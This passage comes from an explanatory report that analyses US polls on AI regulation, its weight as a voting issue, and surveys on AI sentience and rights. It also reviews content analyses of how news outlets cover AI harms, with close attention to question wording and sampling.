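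The Future of Life Institute's respondents also favored outside experts. Their top three choices for who should decide on the development of both expert-level and superhuman AI were international scientific organizations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organizations. Technology companies came fourth. The 15% of respondents who knew least about current AI ranked technology companies first.

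Fox News's poll produced a different ranking because it allowed only one choice and did not include independent experts as an option. When asked whom they trusted most to regulate AI, 28% of voters chose the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Another 11% wanted no regulation. The industry came first only because Fox divided government into three options, which together drew 61%. TechNet reports that in its November poll, 49% wanted Congress to make decisions on AI policy and 17% wanted the president to.

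*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in the Fox results, women and voters under 30 were more likely than men and voters over 65 to favor a careful approach. Yet women and younger voters preferred that the industry oversee its own products, while men and older voters preferred Congress. Some people who want companies to slow down apparently don't want the government to force them to.

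### How wording can enlarge a majority

Common Sense Media's poll is unusually clear evidence that wording affects answers, because the same voters answered two versions of nearly the same question. When Echelon Insights asked about the moratorium directly, 59% opposed it. But 81% agreed with a statement that began by describing AI as exciting and risky and later included the words "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade".

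Part of the 22-point difference probably comes from agreement bias, the tendency of some respondents to agree with any statement. The statement also opens with a premise that almost anyone would accept, and it makes the moratorium sound unreasonable by describing states as sitting on the sidelines. Among Republicans, 78% agreed with the statement and 31% supported the moratorium, so at least 9% did both.

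TechNet used one-sided wording for the opposite purpose. It first asked respondents to choose between national and state policies. It then told them that state legislatures had considered more than 1,000 AI bills that year and asked whether this "fragmented system" would help China. That number exaggerates the burden on companies, because a bill imposes no costs on them unless it passes. TechNet followed with a series of statements about the drawbacks of state laws and only one short argument in their favor. When it repeated its original question, support for a national policy had risen from 71% to 76%.

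The extra arguments explain little of TechNet's majority, since they changed the result by only five points. But the initial 71% wasn't a neutral starting point, because respondents had just rated how worrying it would be for China to win the AI race and how important a national standard was for American influence.

The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, used the same pollster as TechNet. Its question on state laws began with the statement that President Trump had signed an order that "restricts states from enacting their own laws" on AI. The December order directs the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but it doesn't stop states from passing them. The poll also included a more balanced question about a White House dinner for technology executives. In response, 42% thought such events gave companies undue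 influence, 35% thought they let policymakers hear industry's concerns, and 22% weren't sure.

In the Future of Life Institute's poll, respondents rated several approaches to AI development separately, so they could support approaches that conflict. Among people who worked in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both. Another question asked whether various risks were good reasons not to develop superhuman AI, and 23% called the potential extinction of humanity a bad reason. A few may have thought extinction was too unlikely to count, but the phrase "good reason not to develop" probably confused many of them.

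The Future of Life Institute also overstated its results. Its president, Max Tegmark, said in a press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The 95% includes everyone except the 5% who wanted development as quickly as possible, including about 11% who were content for companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes and others who were undecided or held mixed views. The institute described the 5% as supporters of the status quo, although "normal business processes" arguably better describes how companies were developing AI in 2025.

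Fortune (2025) repeated the claim that only 5% supported the status quo. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* instead gave separate figures for those who opposed superhuman AI altogether (30%) and those who would accept it once it was shown to be safe (34%). It also disclosed that the institute funds its publisher.

The polls without an advocacy sponsor have a different weakness, as their questions include little about the drawbacks of regulation. Ipsos named a benefit in each question, either public safety or economic stability, but no drawback. Axios and Harris did mention delayed breakthroughs, but their phrase "get it right the first time" implies that going slowly would prevent mistakes. Respondents might choose differently if they were told that caution would delay a cancer drug by five years.

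Gallup's question mentioned slower development but did not specify which rules the government would keep. Someone who wanted only protection for personal data could give the same answer as someone who wanted a license for every new model. In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% of respondents must have wanted both a technological lead and safety rules that might slow it down. Gallup did not make them choose which they would give up.

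### Why most of the support is probably real

A Fox News poll asked respondents to choose between caution and the race with China, and 80% chose caution. This is some evidence that the majority Gallup found would remain a majority if the question mentioned foreign competition. Agreement bias can't explain the Fox News result, because respondents chose between two options rather than agreeing or disagreeing with a statement.

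Supporters of regulation point out that dozens of polls, compiled by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, had similar results despite different sponsors, samples and questions. Many of the questions are flawed, but in different ways, so they are unlikely to have all reversed the public's true opinion. Pew's question is among the most neutral, since it mentions neither a benefit nor a drawback, and about six in ten adults still worried more about too little regulation than too much. According to the Future of Life Institute, 69% told Quinnipiac University in April 2025 that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. None of these polls found a majority for faster development or weaker rules.

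Researchers at the University of Maryland tested whether people would support a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons after hearing arguments against it. In July and August 2025, they gave 1,202 adults a briefing and arguments for and against the treaty, which experts from each side had reviewed. Afterward, 74% favored the treaty, compared with 81% in 2024. The result shows that people can support restrictions after hearing a serious case against them, but restrictions on weapons that kill without human control are easier to support than restrictions on chatbots.

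Polls provide good evidence that most people lean toward caution. The size of that majority is less certain, ranging from about 60% to 80% depending on how the question is worded. These figures don't measure support for any particular law.

### Agreement between the parties

Majorities in both parties favored rules on AI. In Gallup's survey, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted to keep safety rules even if development slowed. Pew's 2024 survey also found a nine-point gap, with 64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans worrying more about too little regulation than too much. Ipsos found support for regulation in all partisan groups, and support for the weapons treaty in Maryland's survey was nearly equal in the two parties.

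The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) concluded from its October 2025 survey, which Eom and colleagues reported, that AI "is not a polarized issue", although the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to look after the public's interests. In a Gallup and Bentley University survey, 57% of Republicans and 39% of Democrats said they trusted businesses to act in society's interest. People in different parties could therefore agree that AI needs oversight but disagree about who should provide it.

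Preemption was more divisive. In the Institute for Family Studies' November poll, Harris voters opposed it by 70% to 14%, and Trump voters by 43% to 25%. The 43% is a plurality, although the institute claimed "majorities across parties". Nearly a third of Trump voters were unsure, even after the president and some Republican leaders had backed the idea.

### AI as a voting issue

Few Americans mentioned AI when pollsters asked open-ended questions about national problems. According to Gallup (2026), no more than 1% named the advancement of computers or technology as the country's most important problem in any month from November 2025 to May 2026. That category is broader than AI, so the share who had AI in mind may have been even smaller.

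In AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), a December poll of 1,146 adults from a probability panel, respondents could list up to five problems for the government to work on. Immigration came first at 44%. AI was not among the ten most common answers, the tenth of which was taxes at 13%.

Many more voters express concern about AI when pollsters ask about it as part of a list of issues. In Fox's December poll, 63% of voters were extremely or very concerned about AI, up from 56% in May 2023. AI ranked eighth of the ten issues, far behind inflation (90%) and the price of healthcare (86%) but ahead of climate change (58%) and illegal immigration (57%). Voters could say they were concerned about every issue, so the 63% figure does not measure how many votes AI would affect.

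GZERO Media argued that AI was becoming a kitchen-table issue for the 2026 midterms because it affected prices, jobs and political power. Open-ended questions could miss this concern. Someone angry about an electricity bill raised by a nearby data center might answer "the cost of living", and someone who lost work to a chatbot might answer "jobs". Answers about jobs can't include much of this concern, because Gallup (2026) found that no more than 3% named unemployment or jobs in any month from January to July 2026. Answers about the cost of living or inflation could include more, since between 8% and 15% named them.

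In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April 2026 survey of senior congressional staffers, only 6% named AI and data centers among the three issues they expected to matter most to voters in the midterms, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living. In a July survey by Pew Research Center, voters most wanted to hear congressional candidates talk about the economy, and many specifically mentioned prices.

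AI could still matter in politics without being most voters' priority, if a small group cared about it intensely.

### Results from 2026

Demand for regulation continued in 2026. Balara (2026) reports that in a Fox News poll published in May, 77% of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and most put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation. Fox also let respondents rate each institution's responsibility separately, whereas its December question had made them choose only one. In May, 54% said the tech industry should have a great deal of responsibility, 51% said the same of the federal government, and 39% of state governments.

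Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), based on a June survey of 3,152 adults, found that trust in AI remained low and had barely changed since 2025, when 31% trusted it at least somewhat to make fair and unbiased decisions. More people described themselves as knowledgeable about AI (68%, up from 60%), but optimism about its effects on jobs, productivity and the economy had fallen. Still, AI was no closer to becoming a top national concern, and the share naming technology in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* was still only 1% in the fall of 2026.

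## What surveys found about AI sentience and rights

Few pollsters in 2025 asked whether AI systems might have feelings or deserve rights. The main source is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the nonprofit Sentience Institute began in 2021. The institute surveyed a total of 3,500 American adults, once in 2021 and twice in 2023, and published a paper on the results in 2025. In 2023, 20% thought some AI systems were already sentient. Asked about sentient AI, 71% agreed that it deserves respect, 38% supported legal rights for it, and 69% supported a ban on developing it.

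Readers can easily mistake the paper's figures for opinion in 2025 because it came out that year. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that the institute ran another wave in 2025. Detailed results are available for the previous wave, from November and December 2024, when 17% thought sentient AI already existed and 66% supported a ban, according to *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026).

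### Why people can want respect, few rights and a ban

Someone can support a ban on creating sentient AI and still want it treated with respect if it exists, because the ban is about whether to create it and respect is about how to treat it afterward. Legal rights are a separate question about what it could demand in court. Many people think about dogs in a similar way. Someone may want breeders to stop producing dogs with faces so flat that they struggle to breathe, and want owners to be kind to the ones already alive, without thinking dogs should be able to sue.

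The AIMS question also doesn't distinguish between different reasons for supporting a ban. One person might fear that companies would create millions of suffering programs, and another might fear that sentient machines would compete with people or turn on them.

Each of the three views had majority support, but far fewer people may have held all three. If everyone had an opinion on every question, at least 40% must have wanted both respect and a ban, because 71% and 69% add up to 140%. Since 62% did not support legal rights, as few as 2% could have held all three views.

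### AI researchers and the public

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports how AI researchers and the public answered the same questions in May 2024. The public sample was 825 adults from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, with quotas for age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation. The researchers were 582 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal in 2022. Only 6.2% of those who received an invitation took part, but the invitation didn't mention consciousness, so interest in that subject probably had little effect on who accepted.

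Most of the questions were about "subjective experience", which the survey defined as "the ability to experience the world from a single point of view". Examples included seeing, hearing, pleasure and pain. The term therefore covers consciousness in general, not just sentience.

Some respondents estimated the chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by certain dates, and respondents also estimated the chance that they never would. The table gives the median answers.

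| AI with subjective experience | Public | Researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exists in 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| Exists by 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| Exists by 2100 | 60% | 70% |
| Will never exist | 25% | 10% |

Half of the public put the chance for 2024 at 5% or lower, but a minority gave much higher numbers, which raised the average to 16%. Other respondents named the year by which they thought the chance would reach 50%, and the median was 2050 in both groups. They could not answer "never", which probably made the median too early.

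The public and researchers disagreed more about what AI could do without subjective experience. Most of the public thought an AI would need such experience to work as a therapist or judge, or to write complex books. Most researchers did not think it was necessary for any task on the list.

Dreksler and colleagues then asked respondents to suppose they were confident that an AI system had subjective experience. Large majorities of both the public and researchers wanted it to have duties, such as honesty and accountability for its actions. More respondents agreed than disagreed that it should have some protections, including legal protection and the kind of care people give pets. Respondents were least supportive of autonomy, civil and political rights such as voting, and what the survey called computing rights, such as access to energy and updates, though 49% of the public and 35% of researchers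 agreed with computing rights.

Most of the public (66%) agreed that governments should regulate such systems now, while researchers were split, with 41% agreeing and 40% disagreeing. The researchers disagreed mostly about timing, since 78% rejected the idea that governments should never regulate these systems.

| Statement about AI with subjective experience | Public | Researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
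| Governments should regulate it now | 66% agree | 41% agree, 40% disagree |
| Governments should ban it | 31% agree, 41% disagree | 66% disagree |
| Developers should never choose to build it | 41% agree, 31% disagree | 17% agree, 59% disagree |
| Developers should begin adding safeguards now | 85% agree | 68% agree |
| It would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI | 59% agree, 14% disagree | 46% agree, 25% disagree |

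Each respondent saw seven of fourteen such statements, chosen at random, so each percentage comes from about half the sample. The statement about safeguards did not specify who might be harmed, and Dreksler and colleagues caution that their results can't separate concern for AI systems from concern for people. Fear for people seems to have been at least part of the public's motive, since 59% saw extra danger to humanity.

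### Legal protection compared with animals and companies

Whether 38% is a lot of support for legal rights depends on the comparison. In *Protecting sentient artificial intelligence* (2021), Martínez and Winter surveyed 1,061 US adults on Prolific about sentient AI and eight other groups, including animals, companies and people not yet born. They defined sentient AI as AI that can feel pleasure and pain, and told respondents to assume it existed.

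Respondents rated how much the law protects each group and how much it should, from 0 to 100. Sentient AI averaged 24 for current protection and 50 for desired protection. The desired level was 73 for animals and 85 for the environment. Companies had the lowest desired level, at 48, although respondents thought the law protected companies more than any other group. Dreksler and colleagues also found that support for protecting AI was closer to support for protecting businesses than animals.

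Support for specific legal powers was lower. About 35% of respondents accepted or leaned toward letting sentient AI bring a lawsuit in at least some cases, and 33% accepted or leaned toward counting some sentient AI as "persons". Both figures were the lowest for any group, compared with about 48% each for animals. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to support personhood for sentient AI, but there was no clear political difference on lawsuits.

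The personhood result is probably the less reliable of the two. Only 54% of respondents accepted that some companies are persons, although American law already treats companies as persons. Many people apparently understood "person" in the everyday sense, so their answers are weak evidence of whether they would let an AI system own property or sign a contract.

### Consciousness and rights in two 2025 polls

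YouGov (2025) asked 3,516 adults on April 30 how likely it was that some AI systems would "eventually develop consciousness". The six answers received 10%, 17%, 28%, 12%, 8% and 25%. If YouGov listed them in the same order as for a similar question about AI becoming more intelligent than people, 10% thought some systems were already conscious, 45% thought it very or somewhat likely that some would become conscious, 20% thought it unlikely, and 25% weren't sure. That would roughly match Dreksler and colleagues' finding that few people believed conscious AI already existed but many expected it later.

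A September 2025 poll asked about legal rights. Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* (2025) reports these answers:

| View of legal rights for AI | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Some very advanced AIs should have limited rights, such as protections and obligations | 38% |
| No AI should have legal rights, however capable it is | 34% |
| Advanced AIs should eventually have rights similar to humans | 8% |
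| Not sure | 20% |

These results come from 353 people who had used AI for mental health or emotional support, fewer than a quarter of the 1,519 adults in Verasight's *2025 August AI Survey* (2025), so they don't describe the American public. The margin of error is 6.8 points, so the gap between 38% and 34% could easily be noise. People who turn to AI for support are also unusual. Rainie and Husser's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) found that 27% of adult internet users had emotional or social uses for AI in May 2026, and 71% of that group were under 50. If people who use AI for support feel more warmly toward it than others do, support for AI rights among all adults would be lower than Verasight's figures.

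The wording may also have raised support for limited rights, because that answer combined protections with obligations. Someone who wanted an AI system to be held responsible for the damage it causes, but didn't care about its welfare, could have chosen it. Verasight also asked about "very advanced" AI rather than sentient AI, so its question was about what a system can do.

### How many people really believe that AI is sentient

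The share of respondents who say that AI is already sentient depends on the question. In the 2023 AIMS results, 20% thought some AI systems were sentient but only 10% thought ChatGPT was, even though ChatGPT was probably the system they knew best. The others who thought some AI was sentient may have been thinking of a secret laboratory project or a robot from a film, or may have answered a vague question loosely.

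Many people have no firm view. In the 2024 wave, 38% weren't sure whether sentient AI existed. When asked whether it could ever exist, 40% weren't sure, 35% said yes and 25% said no. Dreksler and colleagues warn that people who have thought little about a subject may give unstable answers, and few Americans have had a reason to think about AI sentience.

Asking people to rate AI consciousness on a scale gives a different impression of public opinion than asking a yes-or-no question. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites a study by Colombatto and Fleming in which most Americans attributed some possibility of consciousness to large language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT. Someone who puts the chance at 5% belongs to that majority, but would probably answer no if asked whether ChatGPT is conscious. Headlines could therefore report both that most Americans think AI may be conscious and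 that most don't think it is, even when the survey results are consistent.

People also use words like "conscious" and "sentient" differently. Dreksler and colleagues note that respondents may be more skeptical when a question emphasizes pleasure and pain. In its 2025 poll, the Future of Life Institute treated AI's inability to experience "genuine emotions" as a fact and used the answers to help measure respondents' knowledge of AI. AIMS would have counted the belief that chatbots have emotions as an opinion rather than an error.

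Careless answers could explain part of the 17% to 20% of AIMS respondents who said that sentient AI already exists. The survey uses quotas to match the census, but it recruits from commercial panels of volunteers, where careless answers are more common. In 2024, Sentience Institute gave the same questionnaire to 1,099 people from its usual panels and 1,510 people on Prolific. Of the Prolific sample, 11% thought sentient AI existed, compared with 17% of the usual sample.

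The Prolific respondents had more experience with AI, and 64% had talked with a robot or AI system, compared with 29% of the usual sample. But Pauketat and colleagues found that differences in experience and demographics explained little of the gap between the samples in most attitudes. The Prolific respondents expressed less moral concern for AI and saw less risk from it. One possible reason is that the usual sample included more people who agree with any statement, which would raise its results for both moral concern and perceived risk. Pauketat and colleagues instead consider the usual sample more representative because it matches the census on education and income as well as age and sex.

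### Why support for a ban ranges from 31% to 69%

Sample differences explain only part of the variation in support for a ban. In late 2024, 66% of the usual AIMS sample and 57% of the Prolific sample supported one. A few months earlier, Dreksler and colleagues found 31% support, also using Prolific. Most of the 26-point difference between the two Prolific results probably comes from how the surveys asked about a ban and counted the answers.

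AIMS calculates agreement only among people who gave an opinion, whereas Dreksler and colleagues included neutral and "I don't know" answers in the total. If they had counted only those who agreed or disagreed, support would have been about 43%, still not a majority. The remaining difference may be due to wording. In 2021, AIMS asked people whether they agreed with a statement supporting a worldwide ban on developing "sentience in robots/AIs". "Sentience in robots" may sound more alarming than the academic phrase "subjective experience", which few people associate with films about killer machines.

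The 38% support for legal rights in AIMS also excludes people with no opinion. If one in five adults had no opinion, for example, that would be about 30% of all adults.

Forecasts that Sentience Institute collected before the 2021 wave also suggest that question format matters. Members of Metaculus, a forecasting website, predicted that 24% of adults would support a ban and 15% would support legal rights, but the results were 58% and 37%. On the yes-or-no question of whether AI could ever be sentient, they predicted 39% and the result was 35%. Forecasts that were nearly right on the yes-or-no question but far too low on both statements are what one would expect if some respondents agree with whatever they read, though the forecasters may also have misjudged the public's feelings about sentient AI.

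Another problem with questions about rights is that they ask people to imagine sentient AI, which most of them don't believe exists. Some may answer about the chatbot on their phone instead. One respondent to the 2026 AIMS survey wrote that AI is "something that is not human to be controlled by humans". This person may believe that even a sentient machine should obey people, or may just be describing today's software. Pollsters could distinguish the two by asking respondents afterward what kind of system they had pictured.

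### Less concern for AI by 2026

The newest AIMS results come from Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026). The table compares them with the 2021 wave.

| View | 2021 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some AI is already sentient | 18% | 17% |
| Sentient AI deserves respect | 75% | 64% |
| Sentient AI should have welfare standards | 59% | 51% |
| Support a ban on sentient AI | 58% | 69% |

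The falls in support for respect and welfare standards are too large to be sampling noise if the 2026 sample was about the size of earlier ones. The institute reports that support for legal rights also fell, and that in 2026, 85% wanted AI to be subservient to humans. The timing of the rise in support for a ban is less clear because the institute has published two figures for 2023, 62% and 69%, which probably come from the two separate surveys it ran that year.

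Support for a ban rose as concern for sentient AI fell, which suggests that most new supporters wanted to protect people rather than spare machines from suffering. The institute also found that people felt less socially connected to AI, which may help explain the drop in concern. Another possible reason is that by 2026 people thought of AI as a program that drafts their emails, rather than the sentient robot they had imagined in 2021.

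The 404 Media headline *Americans Don't Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* (Gault, 2026) fits the results on legal rights, which never had majority support in the published AIMS waves. But most respondents still thought sentient AI would deserve respect, and about half still supported welfare standards, which many people would consider a kind of right.

The share who think AI is already sentient barely changed in five years, although chatbots became far more capable and common. This is somewhat surprising, because people began confiding in chatbots during that time, and most people told Dreksler and colleagues that an AI therapist would need subjective experience. The same sixth of the public may have believed in sentient AI all along, or different people may say yes each time, some of them carelessly, and the total happens to stay the same. Researchers can't tell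 which by comparing the totals from each AIMS wave, but they could by asking the same people again a few months later.

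## What content analyses found about news coverage

Content analysis is the systematic coding of many news texts, by people or by software, to record their topics, tone or frames. Some researchers who have applied it to AI coverage conclude that the coverage promotes AI, while others conclude that the coverage frightens people. Most of the articles they studied were published before 2025, so the results mainly describe coverage in the years leading up to the 2025 polls.

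### How researchers turn articles into percentages

Allaham and colleagues, whose articles run from January 2022 to October 2024, worked in four steps:

1. **Collecting.** They searched a global news database for 40 keywords, such as "chatbot", "deepfake" and "facial recognition", and found 921,057 links. Keeping only sites on a curated list of news outlets reduced this to 178,172. They could download just 31,252 articles, because the other pages were missing or behind paywalls.
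2. **Filtering.** They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to pick out the articles that described an effect of AI on people or society, and to summarize each negative effect in a sentence. This left 12,385 articles with at least one harm, including 7,983 from 69 US sites.
3. **Sorting.** GPT-4o then put each of the 36,793 harms into one of seven categories, which came from a database at MIT that combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks.
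4. **Checking.** The researchers labeled 300 articles and 300 harms by hand and compared their labels with the model's.

They report the agreement as an F1 score, which counts both the cases the model missed and the cases it wrongly included. Suppose the researchers label 100 harms as privacy harms, and the model labels 90 that way, 80 of which match. The score is

F1 = 2 × 80 / (100 + 90) = 0.84

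GPT-4o scored 0.82 at recognizing articles that described an effect and 0.90 at sorting harms, where 1 would be a perfect match. It did worst on harms from people's interaction with AI, at 0.76.

### Which harms US outlets reported

| Category | What it includes | Share of US articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Job losses, inequality, weak regulation, energy use | 37.3% |
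| Malicious actors and misuse | Scams, disinformation, cyberattacks, weapons | 31.1% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | Biased decisions, hateful or violent content | 20.2% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Unreliable systems, dangerous capabilities, loss of control | 20.1% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading answers | 19.5% |
| Privacy and security | Leaked personal data, vulnerable software | 14.4% |
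| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance, emotional dependence, loss of human abilities | 9.2% |

These shares add up to about 152% because one article can report several kinds of harm. They are shares of the articles that reported a harm, not of all AI news. About 40% of the articles downloaded across the study's six countries reported a harm. If the US figure was similar, about 15% of all US articles in the collection mentioned a socioeconomic or environmental harm.

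The choice of outlets probably raised the share of articles in the economic category. Forbes, Fortune, Business Insider and CNBC supplied 30% of the US articles. The Wall Street Journal, which has a strict paywall, isn't among the 18 sites that supplied three quarters of them.

The category with the least coverage resembles the public's most common fear. When Pew asked people in June 2025 why they rated AI's risks as high, they most often said that AI would erode human abilities and connections. If people worried most about whatever the news reported most, more of them should have named jobs or scams. This is only weak evidence against agenda-setting, because coverage may have changed after October 2024, especially once outlets began reporting on harm to chatbot users. People can also notice their own reliance on AI without reading about it.

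### Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets

Allaham and colleagues compared US outlets by political leaning using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, which sorts outlets into five groups from left to right. The table shows the two outer groups.

| Harm | Left outlets | Right outlets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% |
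| Discrimination and toxicity | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Left outlets reported economic harm and misuse about equally often, so mainly the right outlets had a distinctive emphasis. Right-center outlets, which include Forbes and Fortune, reported socioeconomic and environmental harm more often than any other group (40.2%), so the pattern doesn't run steadily from left to right.

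Right and left outlets often made opposite complaints within the same category. In the discrimination category, right outlets reported that Google's Gemini had portrayed the founding fathers as people of color, and that ChatGPT's answers might favor the left. Left outlets reported that mortgage software discriminated against applicants of color, and that a facial recognition error had led police to arrest a woman who was eight months pregnant. In the misuse category, right outlets warned that the government would use AI to remove conservative views from the internet, and left outlets warned that AI would spread far-right conspiracy theories.

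Majorities of both parties wanted AI rules in polls, but a conservative and a liberal who both want a law against biased AI could disagree about which systems are biased.

The outlets also differed in how they covered AI safety. Outlets on the right wrote about AI destroying humanity or escaping human control, while outlets on the left wrote about chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break. Allaham and colleagues give these as examples and didn't count them. Their safety category also includes the welfare and rights of AI systems, but they published no separate figure for that topic.

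About 460 of the US articles, or 5.8%, came from right outlets. Three conservative sites, Hot Air, NewsBusters and the Daily Caller, supplied roughly three quarters of those, and Fox News isn't among the top five. The results for the right therefore describe a few websites better than they describe the news most conservatives see.

### Is caution about AI just ordinary bad news?

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared news coverage of AI in North America, China, India and the Middle East from January 2022 to September 2024. The North American outlets were The New York Times, The Washington Post, The Wall Street Journal and Canada's Globe and Mail. Piper and Pearman used two language models to summarize the moral of each article in one sentence and then reduce it to a few keywords. They classified keywords such as "risk", "privacy" and "accountability" as caution, and keywords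 such as "progress" and "efficiency" as innovation.

North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely than articles from the other regions to have a cautionary moral. To find out whether North American journalists were unusually worried about AI or wrote negatively about most things, Piper and Pearman also rated 4,000 articles that contained the term "AI" but were mainly about other subjects. In North America, 33.1% of the articles about AI were negative, compared with 40.8% of those mainly about other subjects.

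Piper and Pearman then compared cautionary morals among articles with the same tone. The gap between North America and the other regions shrank from 15.1 to 5.0 points. They conclude that most of the extra caution reflects general negativity in North American news.

That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it has three weaknesses. First, according to the prompts in the paper's appendix, the models rated how each article portrayed AI, not the article's overall mood. An election story that mentions AI only because someone faked a recording of a candidate would portray AI negatively, but that rating wouldn't show how the newspaper covers elections. The 40.8% may therefore show that articles portray AI more negatively when they are mainly about something else.

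The comparison articles were also more often positive. The paper's coefficients imply that about 29% of them were positive and 31% neutral, compared with about 25% and 42% of North American AI articles. The ratio of negative to positive articles was nearly the same in both groups (about 1.4 to 1), so the AI articles differed mainly in being more often neutral.

Adjusting for tone may also remove too much, because some of the 10 points that disappeared could be real concern about AI. The same models judged both the tone and the moral of each article, and a story that warns about AI will usually portray it negatively. Piper and Pearman note that their analysis can't establish what causes what.

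Tone also varied by subject. In North America, articles about AI in politics were the most negative, followed by those on media, entertainment and law. Articles on health care, finance, retail and computer chips were more positive. The more positive tone on health care fits the polls in which medicine was the main source of optimism about AI.

### Evidence of favorable coverage

*The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, which analyzes 20,581 headlines published between August 2024 and July 2025, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It classifies 18.3% of the headlines as positive and 5.1% as negative, which leaves more than three quarters neutral. The few headlines with a strong slant emphasized opportunities more than risks.

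Two of the five main themes in those headlines were stocks and market forecasts. A positive-sounding headline about rising demand for AI chips is written for investors and gives little indication of whether AI is good for anyone else. The study's abstract doesn't identify the outlets or their countries, so its figures are a poor guide to the tone of US news.

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) also found slightly favorable coverage. Three graduate students coded 208 full articles published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Benefits were more prominent in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%.

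The overall result depends on The Wall Street Journal, which published 100 of the 208 articles and emphasized benefits in 58% of them and costs in 27%. The Washington Post emphasized benefits in 29% of its articles and costs in 50%, and The New York Times did so in 38% and 43%. If each paper had counted equally, the result would have been nearly tied, at 42% for benefits and 40% for costs.

Vicsek and colleagues found that few articles made grandiose promises about AI, so favorable coverage wasn't necessarily hype. More articles described how AI had fallen short of earlier promises. The most common complaint, in 53% of articles, was that AI didn't work well enough. Only five articles mentioned fears of massive job losses. By 2025, pollsters regularly asked about such fears and AI executives regularly spoke about them, so these articles are more useful as a baseline for comparison with later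 coverage than as a description of it.

### Who gets quoted

The coders also recorded whether the people quoted had a stake in the AI product under discussion. They counted university researchers as having a stake if they were developing the product.

| People quoted | Number of articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
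| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Nobody with a stake | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The subject of a story can determine whom the journalist calls. A reporter covering a new product will phone the company that made it, while a reporter covering a wrongful arrest will phone the victim's lawyer. The two stories would differ in tone even if nobody influenced either journalist. Developers may also talk journalists into writing favorable stories, but a favorable tone alone doesn't show that they did.

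Journalists can also disagree with their sources. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38% of those in The New York Times still emphasized costs, compared with 7% in The Wall Street Journal. These percentages come from small numbers of articles, but they suggest that coverage depends on a newspaper's own habits as well as its sources.

Politicians and government officials were more critical than most other sources. Of the 35 articles that quoted them, 63% emphasized costs. Some critical coverage may therefore begin with officials who already want regulation, which makes it harder to argue that the coverage caused their demands for it.

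*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) examined New York Times articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. About 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil society organizations. Articles tended to call industry insiders "AI experts", while one described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert". Barakat works for a firm that is critical of the industry's power, but others could repeat the count fairly easily. The study covers only one newspaper for three months, and a story can quote an executive to challenge him.

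### Hype, alarm or inevitability

A good deal of older evidence supports researchers who say the news hypes AI. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 published studies, most of which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing" of AI.

Samuel, Khanna and colleagues (2025) make the opposite accusation. They analyzed nearly 70,000 headlines and argue that alarmist language contributes to a fear of AI out of proportion to what the technology can do. Analyzing headlines can show how often journalists use frightening words, but not whether readers become frightened. Calling the fear disproportionate also assumes an answer to how dangerous AI is, which headlines can't establish.

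The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of AI coverage in The New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo between June 2020 and September 2023. The researchers found that all three newspapers presented AI's impact as unavoidable but its direction as uncertain. João Magalhães, one of the researchers, argues that this served the interests of large technology companies because it left little room for people who think society could refuse the technology.

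A count of positive and negative articles would miss whether they frame AI as inevitable. Both "AI will cure cancer" and "AI will take your job" imply that AI is coming, and neither suggests that Congress or anyone else could decide otherwise. If such stories affect opinion at all, they might lead people to worry about AI without expecting regulation to help.

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) suggests that the choice hasn't disappeared from public debate altogether. It draws on newspaper articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024, as well as 57 interviews with AI professionals, and identifies three recurring disputes: whether to speed up or slow down AI development, whether AI is designed or emerges from large amounts of computing, and whether it is a tool or something more like a mind.

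### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement among content analyses comes from measuring different things. For example, a hypothetical article headlined "Chipmaker's profit doubles on AI demand" is mostly about the company's earnings, but it includes two paragraphs about families whose electricity bills rose after a data center opened nearby and ends with an analyst telling investors to be careful.

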